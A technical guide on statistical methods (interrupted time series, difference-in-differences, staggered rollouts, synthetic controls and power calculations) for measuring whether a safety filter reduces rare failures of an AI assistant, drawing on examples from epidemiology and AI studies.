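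Their own correction, which uses the largest significant autocorrelation among the first five lags, reduced false alarms to about 5% once the series had 340 points, or 28 years of monthly data. Daily data would reach 340 points within a year, but Xu and colleagues warn against choosing time units so short that most counts are zero. With about 10 failures a month, no time unit gives both a long enough series and large enough counts within a few years.

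These results may be too pessimistic for an AI assistant. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the underlying rate was between 80% and 130% of its average, so the rate would often double or halve even without chance variation. Variation this large may be one of the extreme cases that Safari and colleagues had in mind.

In two published studies, the choice of correction determined whether the interval included no effect. Bottomley and colleagues reanalysed 155 months of hospital admissions for severe childhood pneumonia in Kenya, which introduced a new vaccine in early 2011. All four methods they tried estimated a reduction of about 27%, but the interval was 12 to 40% with ordinary regression and ran from a 2% increase to a 47% reduction with Prais–Winsten. Xu and colleagues found a similar difference with counts when they studied drunk-driving laws in the Chinese city of Shenzhen.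 Their model of daily ambulance call-outs for road injuries estimated a reduction of 8% after one year. The interval was 3 to 14% without a correction, and ran from a 6% increase to a 21% reduction with their correction.

Some models include the previous month's count, Y_(t−1), as a predictor, for instance by adding γ · log(Y_(t−1) + 1). Liu and colleagues use this approach because it is easy to compute, but caution that it makes the coefficients harder to interpret, because a drop in one month lowers the expected count in the next, and so on. If γ is 0.3 and β₂ is −0.5, the rate ratio is 0.61 in the first month but eventually falls to about 0.49, so reporting e^β₂ as the effect would understate the eventual reduction.

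For a short series of rare failures, the operator can fit a simple Poisson or quasi-Poisson model and recalculate the interval under a few assumed values of σ and ρ. The operator may be able to get plausible values from a longer record of a more common failure in the same product.

### Bias when events are few

Suppose failures fall from 10 to 0 with equal exposure. Poisson regression estimates a rate ratio of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Software typically stops at a large negative coefficient and reports a very large standard error, so the result looks insignificant. The exact method for two counts gives an interval of 0 to 0.45 for the ratio, which is strong evidence of a reduction. Month indicators cause the same problem if no failure has ever occurred in July, for example.

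Even when no count is zero, the estimated coefficients are biased if failures are few. With five expected failures after the intervention, the logarithm of the observed count is on average about 0.1 below the logarithm of the expected count, which exaggerates the reduction on the logarithmic scale.

David Firth's correction adds a term to the likelihood that removes most of this bias and keeps the coefficients finite. In a comparison of two periods, this is the same as adding half a failure to each count. With 10 failures in the first period and 0 in the second, the ratio becomes 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05. With 240 and 60 failures, the exposure-adjusted ratio changes only from 0.500 to 0.503. The correction therefore matters little in the three-year example, but a great deal for a failure that happens twice a year.

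Bayesian priors also keep estimates finite, and they can add information that the counts lack. Suppose the operator believes that, apart from seasonal variation, the underlying failure rate is unlikely to change by more than about 20% a year. A normal prior for the trend with a standard deviation of 10% a year expresses this. In the three-year example, this prior narrows the interval for the rate ratio from 0.33–0.77 to about 0.35–0.71, but the narrower interval is misleading if the belief is wrong.

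Priors that suit large datasets may provide no useful information about rare failures. Stockton and colleagues use normal priors with a standard deviation of 10 for the regression coefficients. Under this prior, even a change by a factor of 100 million is plausible for β₂. This does no harm with thousands of events per period, but if no failures occur after the intervention, the prior allows absurdly small rate ratios.

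### Gradual rollouts and wrong dates

The equation assumes that the intervention takes full effect in month t_A, but AI companies often release a change to a small share of users first. Suppose the share of conversations with the filter rises steadily from 0 to 100% between 1 January and 31 March. The assistant then has 71 failures that year instead of 60, and an analyst who treats the filter as fully active from January estimates a rate ratio of 0.59 instead of 0.5.

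Taljaard and colleagues describe two solutions. The analyst can give the rollout its own segment, with a separate level and trend, or leave those months out. Leaving out the first 12 weeks of the ambulance programme did not change their conclusions. In the Kenyan study, an additional indicator for the three months of the vaccine's introduction kept those months from influencing the estimated effect. For the hypothetical assistant, leaving out January to March removes 21 of the 60 failures and widens the interval from the model without a trend to at least 0.36–0.70.

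If the operator knows what share s of conversations passed through the filter each month, it can keep all the data. With a rate ratio of R in filtered conversations, the overall failure rate is 1 − s(1 − R) times the counterfactual rate. Replacing A_t with s in the equation is slightly wrong because it gives a factor of R^s. For R = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the correct factor is 0.75, but this substitution gives 0.71.

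Entering the wrong start date also biases the estimate towards no effect. If the analyst enters 1 January but the filter did not start until 1 April, the estimated ratio is 0.67. If the filter started in January and the analyst enters April, it is 0.54. The second error biases the estimate less because only three of the 27 months before the entered date were filtered. If people may have reacted to an announcement, Stockton and colleagues suggest dating the intervention from when it was first proposed.

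Analysts can also repeat the calculation with nearby start dates. In the vaccine study, the increase in reported hearing problems remained significant when the researchers moved the start one or two quarters later. But choosing the date that gives the largest effect makes false alarms more likely.

### Other changes nearby

AI assistants usually change in more than one way over three years. Suppose the company replaces the underlying model on 1 October, three months before it installs the filter. If the analyst adds a separate level term for the model change, only the 37 failures between October and December can be used to estimate the new model's failure rate without the filter. Even if the seasonal pattern is known and there is no trend, the interval for the filter's effect widens from 0.38–0.66 to about 0.33–0.75.

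Estimates can become unstable when there are too few time points between changes. In *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, van Leeuwen, Lugtig and Feskens (2024) studied the mathematics scores of Dutch primary school pupils around two Covid school closures, with only one round of tests between them. For one group of over 42,000 pupils, the estimated change in the slope of their scores after the first closure was −7.3 in a simple model. It was −1.5 with a term added for the second closure, +24.8 with a curved trend instead, and +38.5 with both. The standard errors were all 0.5 or smaller, so they did not reflect how much the estimates depended on the model. Testing more pupils would not have helped, because the problem was too few test dates.

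Stockton and colleagues call an earlier event that may still affect the outcome a *nuisance interruption*. They studied whether the number of recorded pregnancies in Texas rose after the state banned abortions after about six weeks in 2021. Covid had disrupted medical care since early 2020, and nobody knew what shape its effect had taken. It might have been a lasting step, a slope, a temporary spike or something that followed the number of infections.

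Stockton and colleagues combined many shapes with *Bayesian stacking* instead of choosing one. This method scores each model on how well it predicts later time points from earlier ones, using only data from before the intervention. It then chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the combined predictions as accurate as possible. For Texas, they paired each of 14 shapes for the pandemic's effect with each of 7 sets of other predictors, which made 98 models.

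Simulations tested the method in 12 settings, with 500 datasets each. Every series had 39 points, with a nuisance event at point 20 and the intervention at point 30. In two settings, models that ignored the nuisance event produced 95% intervals that never contained the true effect. Stacking produced intervals that contained the true effect at least 88% of the time in 11 of the 12 settings, but only about 40% of the time in the remaining setting, where none of the candidate models had the right shape.

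The results for Texas were inconclusive. The four versions of the analysis estimated between 35,000 and 43,000 additional pregnancies, but every interval ran from a decrease of over 30,000 to an increase of over 140,000. These are large counts, and the method has not been tested on rare ones yet. With 10 failures a month, dozens of candidate models would predict about equally well, so the weights would mostly reflect chance.

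Stacking also can't show whether a nuisance effect continued after the intervention. The candidate models for Texas include a step that lasts and a step that ends when the ban begins. These two models are identical until the ban, so the earlier data can't distinguish them, but they lead to different counterfactuals. Judging which is more plausible requires outside knowledge. Stockton and colleagues exclude events that coincide with the intervention, because a single time series can't separate their effects. Adding a comparison group can separate them if the group was affected only by the other event.

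### Checks on the model

An analyst can test a model by pretending that the intervention happened earlier, on a *placebo date*. The model should find no effect on that date. The analysis must use only data from before the real intervention, or the real effect will bias the result. With the assistant's first two years of data and a placebo date of 1 January in the second year, the model compares 120 expected failures with another 120.

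When failures are rare, passing this placebo test means little. The interval for the placebo effect would run from about 0.78 to 1.29, so the test would usually miss a lasting shift of 10%. Repeating the test at many dates is more informative if the record is long. If far more than 5% of the placebo effects are significant, the model's standard errors are probably too small. In a short record, the placebo periods overlap so much that they provide little independent evidence.

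The analyst can also check outcomes that the intervention should not affect. A filter against dangerous self-harm advice should not change how often the assistant invents book titles. If this error occurs 300 times per 100,000 conversations, the operator sees about 1,500 cases a month and can detect small changes. A fall of 10% on the filter's start date would suggest that something else had changed, such as the grader or the mix of users. A good control outcome depends on the same grader and users as the failure of interest. Violent content would be a poor choice if the filter might block some of it.

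Stockton and colleagues recommend a similar test for the model's predictors, which the intervention must not affect either. If the share of conversations about self-harm jumps when the filter starts, adjusting for that share could hide part of the filter's effect or create a false one.

The operator should write down its whole model in advance, not just the method of seasonal adjustment. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) applied six methods to 190 published series. Bottomley and colleagues report that pairs of methods gave different results for statistical significance in 4 to 25% of comparisons. In one hospital's data on *C. difficile* infections before and after a change in cleaning, the p-value for the level change ranged from 0.002 to 0.095 depending on the method.

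The written plan should specify the start date, time unit, definition of exposure, seasonal terms, and how the analysis will handle the rollout, overdispersion, and autocorrelation. It should also state whether the model will include a trend and a slope change. If the assistant's filter prevented 35% of failures instead of half, the expected interval would be 0.50–0.84 without a trend and 0.43–0.98 with one. With a slope change as well, the interval for the first month would be 0.40–1.06, so an operator that chose the model afterwards could choose whether the result was significant.

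## Comparison groups and staggered releases

A comparison group can separate a filter's effect from other changes on the same date, because users without the filter go through the same exams, holidays and news as those who have it.

### How a shared season cancels

Suppose an operator switches on a filter for one group of users but not for a second group. Beforehand, the failure rate is a in the first group and b in the second. In the next period, the season multiplies both rates by s, and the filter also multiplies the first group's rate by R.

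| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with the filter | a | a · s · R | s · R |
| Group without it | b | b · s | s |

Dividing the first group's rate ratio by the second's gives

(s · R) / s = R

The seasonal effect cancels, so the operator doesn't have to estimate it. The groups can also have different failure rates, because a and b cancel too. If failures fall from 42 to 12 with the filter and from 42 to 23 without it, the ratio of the two ratios is about 0.5. Economists call this design *difference-in-differences* because the divisions become subtractions on a logarithmic scale.

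Anything else that multiplies both rates equally also cancels, such as a grader that starts to miss more failures, but false positives do not.

With many time points, the design becomes a *controlled interrupted time series*. A version for counts is

log(μ) = log(E) + α_t + γZ + δZA_t

Here Z is 1 for the group with the filter and 0 for the other, A_t is 1 once the filter is on, and e^δ is the ratio of rate ratios. Each month of the record has its own level α_t, which both groups share, so the model needs no sine waves or month indicators. Only the split of each month's failures between the two groups affects the estimate, as in the exact test for two counts. *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (Linden, 2026) uses the standard version for continuous outcomes, which has four coefficients for the control group's level and trend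 before and after the intervention, and four for how the treated group differs.

### When the groups do not change in proportion

The design assumes that both failure rates would have changed by the same factor without the filter. If the season multiplies one group's rate by s₁ and the other's by s₂, the estimate is R · s₁/s₂ instead of R.

Suppose an operator releases a useless filter in the United States on 1 April and uses Australia, where the seasons are opposite, as the control. If failures follow the hypothetical assistant's seasonal pattern in the US and the same pattern shifted by six months in Australia, the failure rate falls by 45% in the US and doubles in Australia. The filter appears to prevent 73% of failures. Without a control group, it would have appeared to prevent 45%.

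Differences between users within one country can have the same effect on a smaller scale. People who install updates promptly may use an assistant for different purposes than people who don't, and business customers include few students. A control group doesn't remove regression to the mean either. If the operator releases the filter first where failures have just been unusually frequent, only that group's rate is likely to fall back.

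The estimate also depends on whether changes in the two groups are compared by division or subtraction. Suppose a filter released only to teenagers has no effect, and the initial failure rates are 4 per 100,000 among teenagers and 1 per 100,000 among adults. If both rates halve in spring, division correctly shows no effect, but with subtraction the filter appears to prevent 1.5 failures per 100,000. If the season instead removes 0.5 failures per 100,000 from both groups, subtraction gives the right answer, but with division the filter appears to raise failures by 75%. The choice matters less when the groups have similar failure rates.

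An operator can check whether failures in the groups followed the same trend before the filter was introduced, but this check is weak when failures are rare. With 120 failures per group in each of two earlier years, the interval for the relative change between the groups runs from 0.70 to 1.43, so the groups could diverge by a third in a year without a significant result.

*Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (Linden, 2026) adds a second control group. Its example is California's 1988 cigarette tax, with Idaho and Montana as the first control and Colorado as the second. After the tax, the yearly trend in cigarette sales per person fell by 2.07 packs more in California than in Idaho and Montana, and by 1.76 packs more than in Colorado. The two control groups' trends differed by only 0.31 packs (interval −2.03 to 1.41). If they had diverged, at least one would have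 been a poor comparison for California.

The estimate that Linden calls a triple difference is an ordinary comparison with Colorado, because the first control group cancels out in his own algebra. He also treats a non-significant difference before the tax as evidence of balance. Colorado's starting level was 12 packs per person (about 10%) higher than that of Idaho and Montana, but he counted the groups as balanced because the p-value was 0.07. When failures are rare, almost any two groups would pass such a test.

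### The price in failures

Each of the four counts varies by chance. If they are independent and follow Poisson distributions, the variance of the logarithm of the estimate is approximately

1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + 1/x₃ + 1/x₄

where the x's are the failures before and after in the two groups. The smallest count dominates the sum. If one of the four is 5, the variance is at least 0.2, and the interval extends from the estimate divided by 2.4 to the estimate multiplied by 2.4, however many failures the other three contain.

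For a filter that halves failures from 1 April, three months of data on each side give these intervals:

| Source of the seasonal correction | With filter | Without filter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season known exactly | 42 → 12 | none | 0.26–0.96 |
| Similar product, ten times the failures | 42 → 12 | 418 → 232 | 0.26–0.98 |
| Similar product, as many failures | 42 → 12 | 42 → 23 | 0.22–1.14 |
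| The operator's own users, in two halves | 21 → 6 | 21 → 12 | 0.16–1.60 |

A large control group adds almost no uncertainty, but one the same size as the treated group widens the interval enough to include 1. Correcting for the season is still worthwhile in spring, because it raises the standard error of the log ratio from 0.33 to 0.42, while ignoring the season would bias the log ratio by 0.59. Splitting the operator's own users adds the most uncertainty, because it divides the same failures among four cells. Random assignment makes two of those cells unnecessary.

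### Ranking the designs

The table lists the designs in order of how much the operator must assume, starting with the least. The intervals are again for a filter that halves failures, and they use the hypothetical assistant's average of 2 failures per 100,000 conversations.

| Design | Conversations checked | 95% interval | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random halves, one year | 6 million | 0.32–0.78 | users with and without the filter do not affect each other |
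| Random 5% held back, one year | 6 million | 0.32–0.78 | the same |
| Four regions in turn, one year | 6 million | 0.24–1.05 | regions would have changed in proportion |
| Another product as control, one year before and one after | 24 million | 0.34–0.75 | the two products would have changed in proportion |
| Synthetic control | varies | no general formula | the match before the filter would have lasted |

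The other product gives the narrowest interval only because the operator checks four times as many conversations over twice as long. The interval does not include the error from using a control with a different seasonal pattern.

### Random assignment and held-back groups

If the operator assigns users at random, the two groups have the same expected failure rate before the filter. The operator can then compare the groups directly without the earlier counts, so the variance is the sum of two reciprocals instead of four. Over a year, the hypothetical assistant would have 60 failures in one half and 30 in the other. The resulting interval is about as narrow as the one from the single-series regression with a trend term, which used three years of data and had to assume a straight trend.

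The operator should assign versions by user, not by conversation, so that nobody switches between them. The groups can still affect each other. Suppose people blocked by the filter open second accounts, and a third of the 30 prevented failures reappear in the group without the filter. There are then 30 failures with the filter and 70 without it, and the ratio is 0.43 instead of 0.5. Clustering is also a problem when failures are rare. If one person accounts for 20 of the 60 failures, the operator has far less information than 60 independent failures would provide, and should count affected users as well as failures.

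Holding back a small random group after a general release gives the same protection against seasonal effects and can continue for longer, which matters when failures accumulate slowly. It can also show whether the effect fades. If the operator checked every group in proportion to its size, a 5% group would account for only 6 of the year's expected 120 failures, giving an interval of 0.22–1.16. The operator can instead check a larger share of the held-back group's conversations. If the assistant handles 5 million conversations a month, the held-back group produces 250,000, and checking all of them along with 250,000 from everyone else is as precise as splitting all users in half.

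### Withholding a safety measure

The larger the held-back group, the more people experience failures that the filter would have prevented. With 5 million conversations a month, 1,200 failures a year would occur without the filter. Withholding it for a year would allow about 300 preventable failures if half the users were held back, and about 30 if 5% were.

Thirty invented book titles may be acceptable for the sake of a reliable answer, but thirty instances of dangerous advice about suicide are much harder to defend, especially if earlier tests already indicate that the filter works. The case for a held-back group is stronger when the operator does not know whether the filter helps, because nobody can then tell in advance which group will be better off. A filter might also turn away people who are looking for help, and without a comparison group that harm could go unnoticed for years.

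Random assignment does the least harm when the operator already planned to release the filter gradually. If engineers plan to start with 10% of users to catch software faults, choosing that 10% at random does not delay anyone's protection. The operator can also set in advance a date by which everyone gets the filter and a threshold for ending the comparison early. When failures are few, however, stopping the comparison at the first impressive result tends to exaggerate the effect. For language models, running the same past conversations through both versions avoids exposing users to the weaker one.

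Some changes cannot be staggered or tested against a comparison group. Consent from users does not cover third parties, such as pedestrians near an automated car, and a regulator may require a fix everywhere at once. *Interrupted Time Series for Assessing the Causality of Intervention Effects* (2024) notes that a randomised rollout may be impossible for new legislation, and mentions cost as another obstacle. Software companies rarely face the cost problem, because they already control which users receive which version.

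### Releasing by region or product

A staggered release reaches every group eventually, and groups still waiting serve as controls. If the order is random, statisticians call it a *stepped-wedge* trial. Unlike a single launch, a staggered release starts the intervention at several points in the season, so a coincidence would have to recur on each group's launch date to imitate the effect.

Suppose the assistant serves four regions of equal size, and the filter reaches them on 1 April, 1 July, 1 October and the following 1 January. The interval after the first calendar year is 0.24–1.05. If a longer record establishes each region's usual share of failures, the interval narrows to 0.28–0.90. Both intervals are wider than with random halves, because no region has the filter in the first quarter, and the groups with and without it are unequal in the second and fourth. After that, every region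 has the filter, so later failures can't be compared with those of a group without it over the same dates.

Regions that already have the filter can be misleading controls for regions that get it later. Suppose users in the first region learn to get around the filter, and its rate ratio drifts from 0.5 to 0.8. Failures there rise by 60% while the second region's fall by half, so comparing the two gives a rate ratio of 0.5/1.6, or 0.31, for the second region instead of the correct 0.5. Comparing each region only with regions that don't have the filter yet avoids this error but leaves fewer failures to analyse. Methods that handle such problems differ in how much data they need. *Power Analysis for Difference-in-Differences Studies with Staggered Treatment Adoption* compared eight of them on simulated education data and found that their statistical power varied substantially.

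Pooling several products that all change on the same date also increases the number of failures available to analyze. *Assessing Health Care Interventions via an Interrupted Time Series Model* (Cruz, Gillen and colleagues, 2018) pools patient satisfaction data from five hospital units and estimates a single date of change for all five. But without an untreated unit for comparison, pooling makes a seasonal fall in failures look more certain, just as checking more conversations does.

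### Control series without random assignment

When an operator releases the filter to all users of a product at once, it can still use data from another product, or from customers whose contracts delay the update, as a control series. *Are We in Control?* (Manca, Mackay and Lewsey, 2026) compares four ways to include such a series in a regression: a controlled interrupted time series, a simpler difference-in-differences model, a single series of the differences between the groups, and a single series with the control as a predictor.

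Subtracting the control group's count from the treated group's, or using it as a predictor, works poorly when failures are rare. *De-implementation of healthcare interventions post-COVID-19* subtracted the control's monthly count from the treated count for each medical procedure and fitted straight lines to the differences. With 10 failures a month, the differences would often be negative, and a Poisson model can't describe negative numbers. Using the control's count as a predictor treats its chance variation as real, so the model usually underestimates how closely the groups move together and corrects too little for the season.

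Linden's simulation study, *Power Considerations for Multiple-Group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis* (2026), varied the number of time points and control units, among other things. Its main findings, which Linden reports in his later paper on second control groups, were that power increased with longer series and more control units, and that power to detect changes in trend was highest when the intervention started at the midpoint.

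When failures are rare, adding controls helps only to a limited extent, because it reduces only two of the four reciprocals. In the April example, the interval would be no narrower than 0.26–0.96 even with unlimited controls. The best start date also shifts slightly. For a filter that halves failures, with a control of equal size and no trend to estimate, about 55% of the time should fall after the start, because those months contain fewer failures.

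Power figures also depend on how the analyst handles autocorrelation. Linden compared two corrections by simulating one treated series and four controls, with 10 to 100 time points and 2,000 datasets per setting. Newey–West leaves the regression estimate unchanged and adjusts its standard error. With mild autocorrelation, it falsely detected a change in trend in about 25 to 35% of datasets. With strong, lasting autocorrelation, the share rose with the length of the series and reached 50 to 57% at 100 points. Prais–Winsten regression kept the false detection rate at or below about 13%. It also detected fewer real changes, but much of Newey–West's apparent advantage came from its tendency to detect changes whether or not they were real. *Adjustment for autocorrelation in multiple-group (controlled) interrupted time series analysis* found the same trade-off with simpler autocorrelation.

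Sudden changes in level were harder to detect. When each error depended strongly on the previous two, power stayed between about 45 and 70% even with 100 time points. The simulated changes were two to three times the standard deviation of the new noise added at each time point, whereas halving the hypothetical assistant's 10 monthly failures is a change of only 1.6 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the simulations used normally distributed errors instead of small counts, but it gives little reason to expect that four control series would make up for a short record.

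### Synthetic controls

When no single untreated product resembles the treated one, evaluators can use a *synthetic control*, a weighted average of several untreated series. They choose the weights so that the average matches the treated series before the intervention. The estimated effect is the difference between the treated series and the synthetic control after the intervention.

*What is the impact of psychiatric decision units on mental health crisis* (Goldsmith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes a plan for such a study of short-stay units at four English mental health trusts. The researchers intended to build the controls from other trusts and to ask every trust whether it had a similar unit, because a control that already has the intervention makes the effect look smaller. An AI company using competitors' products as controls would have to ask the same question, since a competitor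 may have added its own filter without announcing it.

The strength of a synthetic control depends mainly on how well it matches the treated unit before the intervention, not on the number of units, according to the trial protocol *Practice facilitation to implement stepped care for unhealthy alcohol use*. When failures are rare, a close match can be misleading. The hypothetical assistant's monthly counts have a seasonal variance of 12.5 and a chance variance of 10, so chance accounts for 44% of the variation. A mixture of comparison series that follows every rise and fall has fitted chance events that will not recur. With 12 months of data and 20 candidate series, some mixture may match almost perfectly by chance. The operator would do better to match on a more common failure or on the mix of requests, and to use only a few candidate series whose users are similar to the assistant's.

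### Models with and without internet access

In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used a comparison group to separate changes in language models from changes in the news. They put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from 23 July to 12 November 2024. Eight models had no internet access, three were versions of those eight that could search Google, and the twelfth, from Perplexity, had search built in.

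An update to a model could affect its answers with or without search, but election news could reach only the versions with search. The researchers also divided the questions into those about current events, those about matters that the campaign should not affect, such as a candidate's earlier career, and 32 from tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. In real traffic, a change in who is asking can affect the results, but it could not do so here because the questions stayed the same.

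Cen and colleagues converted each model's answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then measured how far each answer was from the model's average answer to the same question. For models without internet access, this distance jumped on three dates. The jump on 2 October appeared only in GPT-4o and coincided with OpenAI's switch to a newer version. Cen and colleagues found no clear explanation for the jumps on 3 and 24 September.

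The jump on 3 September affected several models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google's Gemini. One of the affected models was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the study had requested a fixed version dated 20 June. The version of the study's Perplexity model also changed on 3 September. A change in the researchers' own software could explain this coincidence better than simultaneous updates by two competitors, though the paper does not establish this. Because the affected models had no internet access, news could not have caused the jump directly, but a change in measurement could have.

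The comparison also failed in one respect, because the researchers cut off answers after 128 tokens to save money. Models with search often began by restating the question and reached the limit before answering it, so their answers looked alike from day to day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search therefore seemed unaffected by the jumps that appeared in the version without it. The study measured changes in wording and meaning, not failures, but the same fault could distort a safety comparison. If a grader sees only the beginning of each reply and one version starts with a long preamble, that version will seem to fail less often.

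## How many failures a study needs

Before it starts counting failures, an operator should work out how many it needs. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means they miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

### From a rate ratio to a number of failures

Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the expected numbers of failures before and after the intervention, and let R be the true rate ratio. The logarithm of the estimated ratio varies around ln R with a standard error of about √(1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁). A result is significant at the two-sided 5% level if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In one study out of five, chance moves the estimate more than 0.84 standard errors towards zero. For 80% power, ln R must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from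 zero. Squaring this condition gives

1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁ = (ln R / 2.80)²

With equal exposure, μ₁ is R · μ₀, so

μ₀ = (1 + 1/R) · (2.80 / ln R)²

To detect a halving of the failure rate, a study needs 3 × 16.3, or about 49, failures before the intervention. The last two columns of the table convert these failures into conversations. The operator has to check the same number of conversations again after the intervention.

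| Reduction | Expected failures before | Expected failures after | Conversations before, at 2 failures per 100,000 | Conversations before, at 1 failure per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20 | 5 | 1 million | 200 million |
| 50% | 49 | 24 | 2.4 million | 490 million |
| 20% | 354 | 283 | 18 million | 3.5 billion |
| 10% | 1,491 | 1,342 | 75 million | 15 billion |

With 500,000 conversations a month, the operator of the hypothetical assistant needs about five months on each side to detect a halving of the failure rate, three years to detect a 20% reduction and more than twelve years to detect a 10% reduction. If the failure happened once in 10 million conversations, even a halving would take 80 years on each side to detect. Studies of common failures need far less data. GPT-5.4 made about 322 untrue statements per 100,000 replies, so 15,000 replies from each version would be enough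 to detect a halving, and 460,000 to detect a 10% reduction.

*Sample size calculations for skewed distributions* (Cundill and Alexander, 2015) tested this kind of formula on simulated Poisson counts, with 10,000 datasets per setting. The formula gave close to the intended power, and slightly more than intended for large effects. A formula based on the difference between the two rates instead of their ratio did about as well. To detect a halving of the failure rate, it requires 47 failures instead of 49.

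A long record of the old version reduces the amount of later data needed, but only up to a point. Even if the earlier failure rate were known exactly, the formula would still require about 16 failures after the intervention to detect a halving, so the hypothetical operator would need a little over three months of later data instead of five. Likewise, with fewer than about 16 expected failures before the intervention, no amount of later data gives 80% power to detect a halving.

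McLeod and Vingilis (2005), in *Power Computations for Intervention Analysis*, give an example of an autocorrelated series in which a longer follow-up cannot fully make up for a short baseline. The series has 24 time points before the change, and neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a step of 1.5 standard deviations with 90% power takes 23 points after the change, or 10 if the earlier average is already known. If that average has to be estimated, the study cannot detect a step smaller than 1.12 standard deviations with 90% power, however long it runs.

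They used such calculations to plan a study of late-night road deaths in Ontario, where bar closing time moved from 1 am to 2 am in 1996. With 60 months of records, they would have had a 76% chance of detecting a rise of one standard deviation. With 84 months, the chance was 87%, so they and their funder decided to pay for the extra data.

### What overdispersion adds

If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the operator needs twice as many failures to detect a halving, or 98 before the intervention. But this assumes that the variance stays at twice the mean when the operator checks more conversations, which is often wrong.

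Suppose the underlying failure rate itself varies from month to month by 20% around its expected level, and the months are independent. This variation adds 1/25 to the relative variance of each monthly count, however many conversations the operator checks. With m months on each side, the condition becomes

1/μ₀ + 1/μ₁ + 2/(25m) = (ln R / 2.80)²

Even with unlimited conversations, a study then needs at least 13 months on each side to detect a 20% reduction and 57 months to detect a 10% reduction. Two months could be enough to detect a 50% reduction.

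Cundill and Alexander planned a trial of a vaccine against hookworm, a parasite that researchers measure by counting eggs in stool samples. They expected the vaccine to lower the average count from 71.4 to 50, but people vary enormously in how many worms they carry, so the trial needed 505 people per group for 90% power. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution, the same formula would have required only three per group. Counting more eggs per person would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between people.

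Planners often have to guess the overdispersion. Chen, Röver and colleagues (2026), in *Trial design considerations in the face of overdispersion and time-varying event rates*, combined data from the control groups of 62 asthma trials. They measure overdispersion with a parameter φ, where a patient's attack count has mean μ and variance μ(1 + φμ). They estimated φ at 1.53, with an interval of 0.60 to 2.83. NAVIGATOR, a large trial, had assumed 0.42. At 0.9 attacks a year, a trial needs about 70 patients per group by their formula to detect a halving of the attack rate if φ is 0.42, but about 105 if it is 1.53. Across the interval for φ, the number ranges from 75 to 147.

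Differences between users matter less for rare AI failures, because hardly any user experiences more than one. Someone who has 100 conversations a year with the hypothetical assistant would experience an average of 0.002 failures a year. A φ of 1.53 would raise the variance of that person's count by only 0.3%. But if a small number of users deliberately provoked failures, φ would be far larger.

Chen and colleagues also estimated that attack rates fell by 1.8% a year, but the interval ran from a fall of 7.5% to a rise of 4.3%. If the failure rate is lower than expected, a study of fixed length records too few failures. In a comparison of random halves, the operator can avoid this by planning to stop after a fixed total of failures instead of on a fixed date.

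### What trend and season add

Each model term that overlaps with the intervention increases the number of failures a study needs. The table applies when the intervention halves the failure rate, the data are monthly, and the model fits the seasonal pattern with one sine-cosine pair.

| Estimated besides the level change | Months before and after | Multiplier | Expected failures before |
|---|---|---|---|
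| Nothing | any equal periods | 1 | 49 |
| Season | 6 and 6 | 5.3 | 260 |
| Season | 12 and 12 | 1 | 49 |
| Trend | 12 and 12 | 3.7 | 180 |
| Trend and season | 12 and 12 | 8.2 | 400 |
| Trend and season | 24 and 24 | 4.2 | 200 |
| Trend and season, variance twice the mean | 12 and 12 | 16 | 800 |

(The multipliers treat expected counts as constant within each period. The multiplier for six months on each side is lower than the 5.9 calculated earlier because months after a halving contain fewer failures and so carry less weight.)

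With one year of data on each side of the intervention, adding a seasonal term does not by itself increase the number of failures a study needs, but it more than doubles the number of extra failures needed to account for a trend. Within a single year, a steady rise looks partly like a seasonal wave, which makes it hard to estimate the trend used in the counterfactual.

The hypothetical assistant is expected to fail 120 times in the year before the filter and 60 times in the year after. A simple comparison of the two years has 99% power to detect this halving, but a model with terms for trend and season has only 33%. With two years of data before the filter and two after, the model's power rises to 86%.

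### What the simulation studies found

Published rules of thumb for interrupted time series set a minimum of 3, 6, 8 or 10 time points before and after the intervention. Hawley, Ali and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size and power considerations for ordinary least squares interrupted time series*, showed why counting time points is not enough. Their simulated series had 6 to 50 points, with an average of 5 to 200 events at each. The intervention reduced events by 15%, 34%, 50% or 75%, as either a sudden step or a change in slope. They generated 1,000 datasets per scenario and fitted straight lines to the share of patients who had an event.

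With 14 points before and 14 after, detecting a 34% step with 80% power required over 1,000 patients per point. Before the intervention, 3.5% of patients had an event, which gives about 35 events per point, or 490 across the 14 points before the intervention. The formula above, with a multiplier for the trend term, gives about 440. The number of patients in the simulation varied from point to point, which adds noise and may explain the small difference.

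Nearly all scenarios with a 15% step change had less than 80% power. A slope change that reduced events by 75% on average was usually detectable with more than 24 time points, even with five events at each. Splitting the same patients among more time points added little power unless the series was very short. The simulations did not include seasonality, autocorrelation, or effects that start late or wear off, so a real study of seasonal failures would usually need more events.

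Liu and colleagues simulated counts directly, with 18 to 96 time points divided equally before and after the intervention. In the absence of autocorrelation, their Poisson model had the following power to detect a level change:

| Time points | 24 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% reduction | 17% | 39% | 55% | 80% | 99% |
| 63% reduction | 31% | 75% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

With 48 points and strongly overdispersed counts, power to detect the 63% reduction was 45% instead of 75%. Each figure comes from only 200 datasets, so it can be off by about 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not vary the number of events per time point separately, so an operator cannot conclude from the table that 80 months are enough for a failure that happens twice a month.

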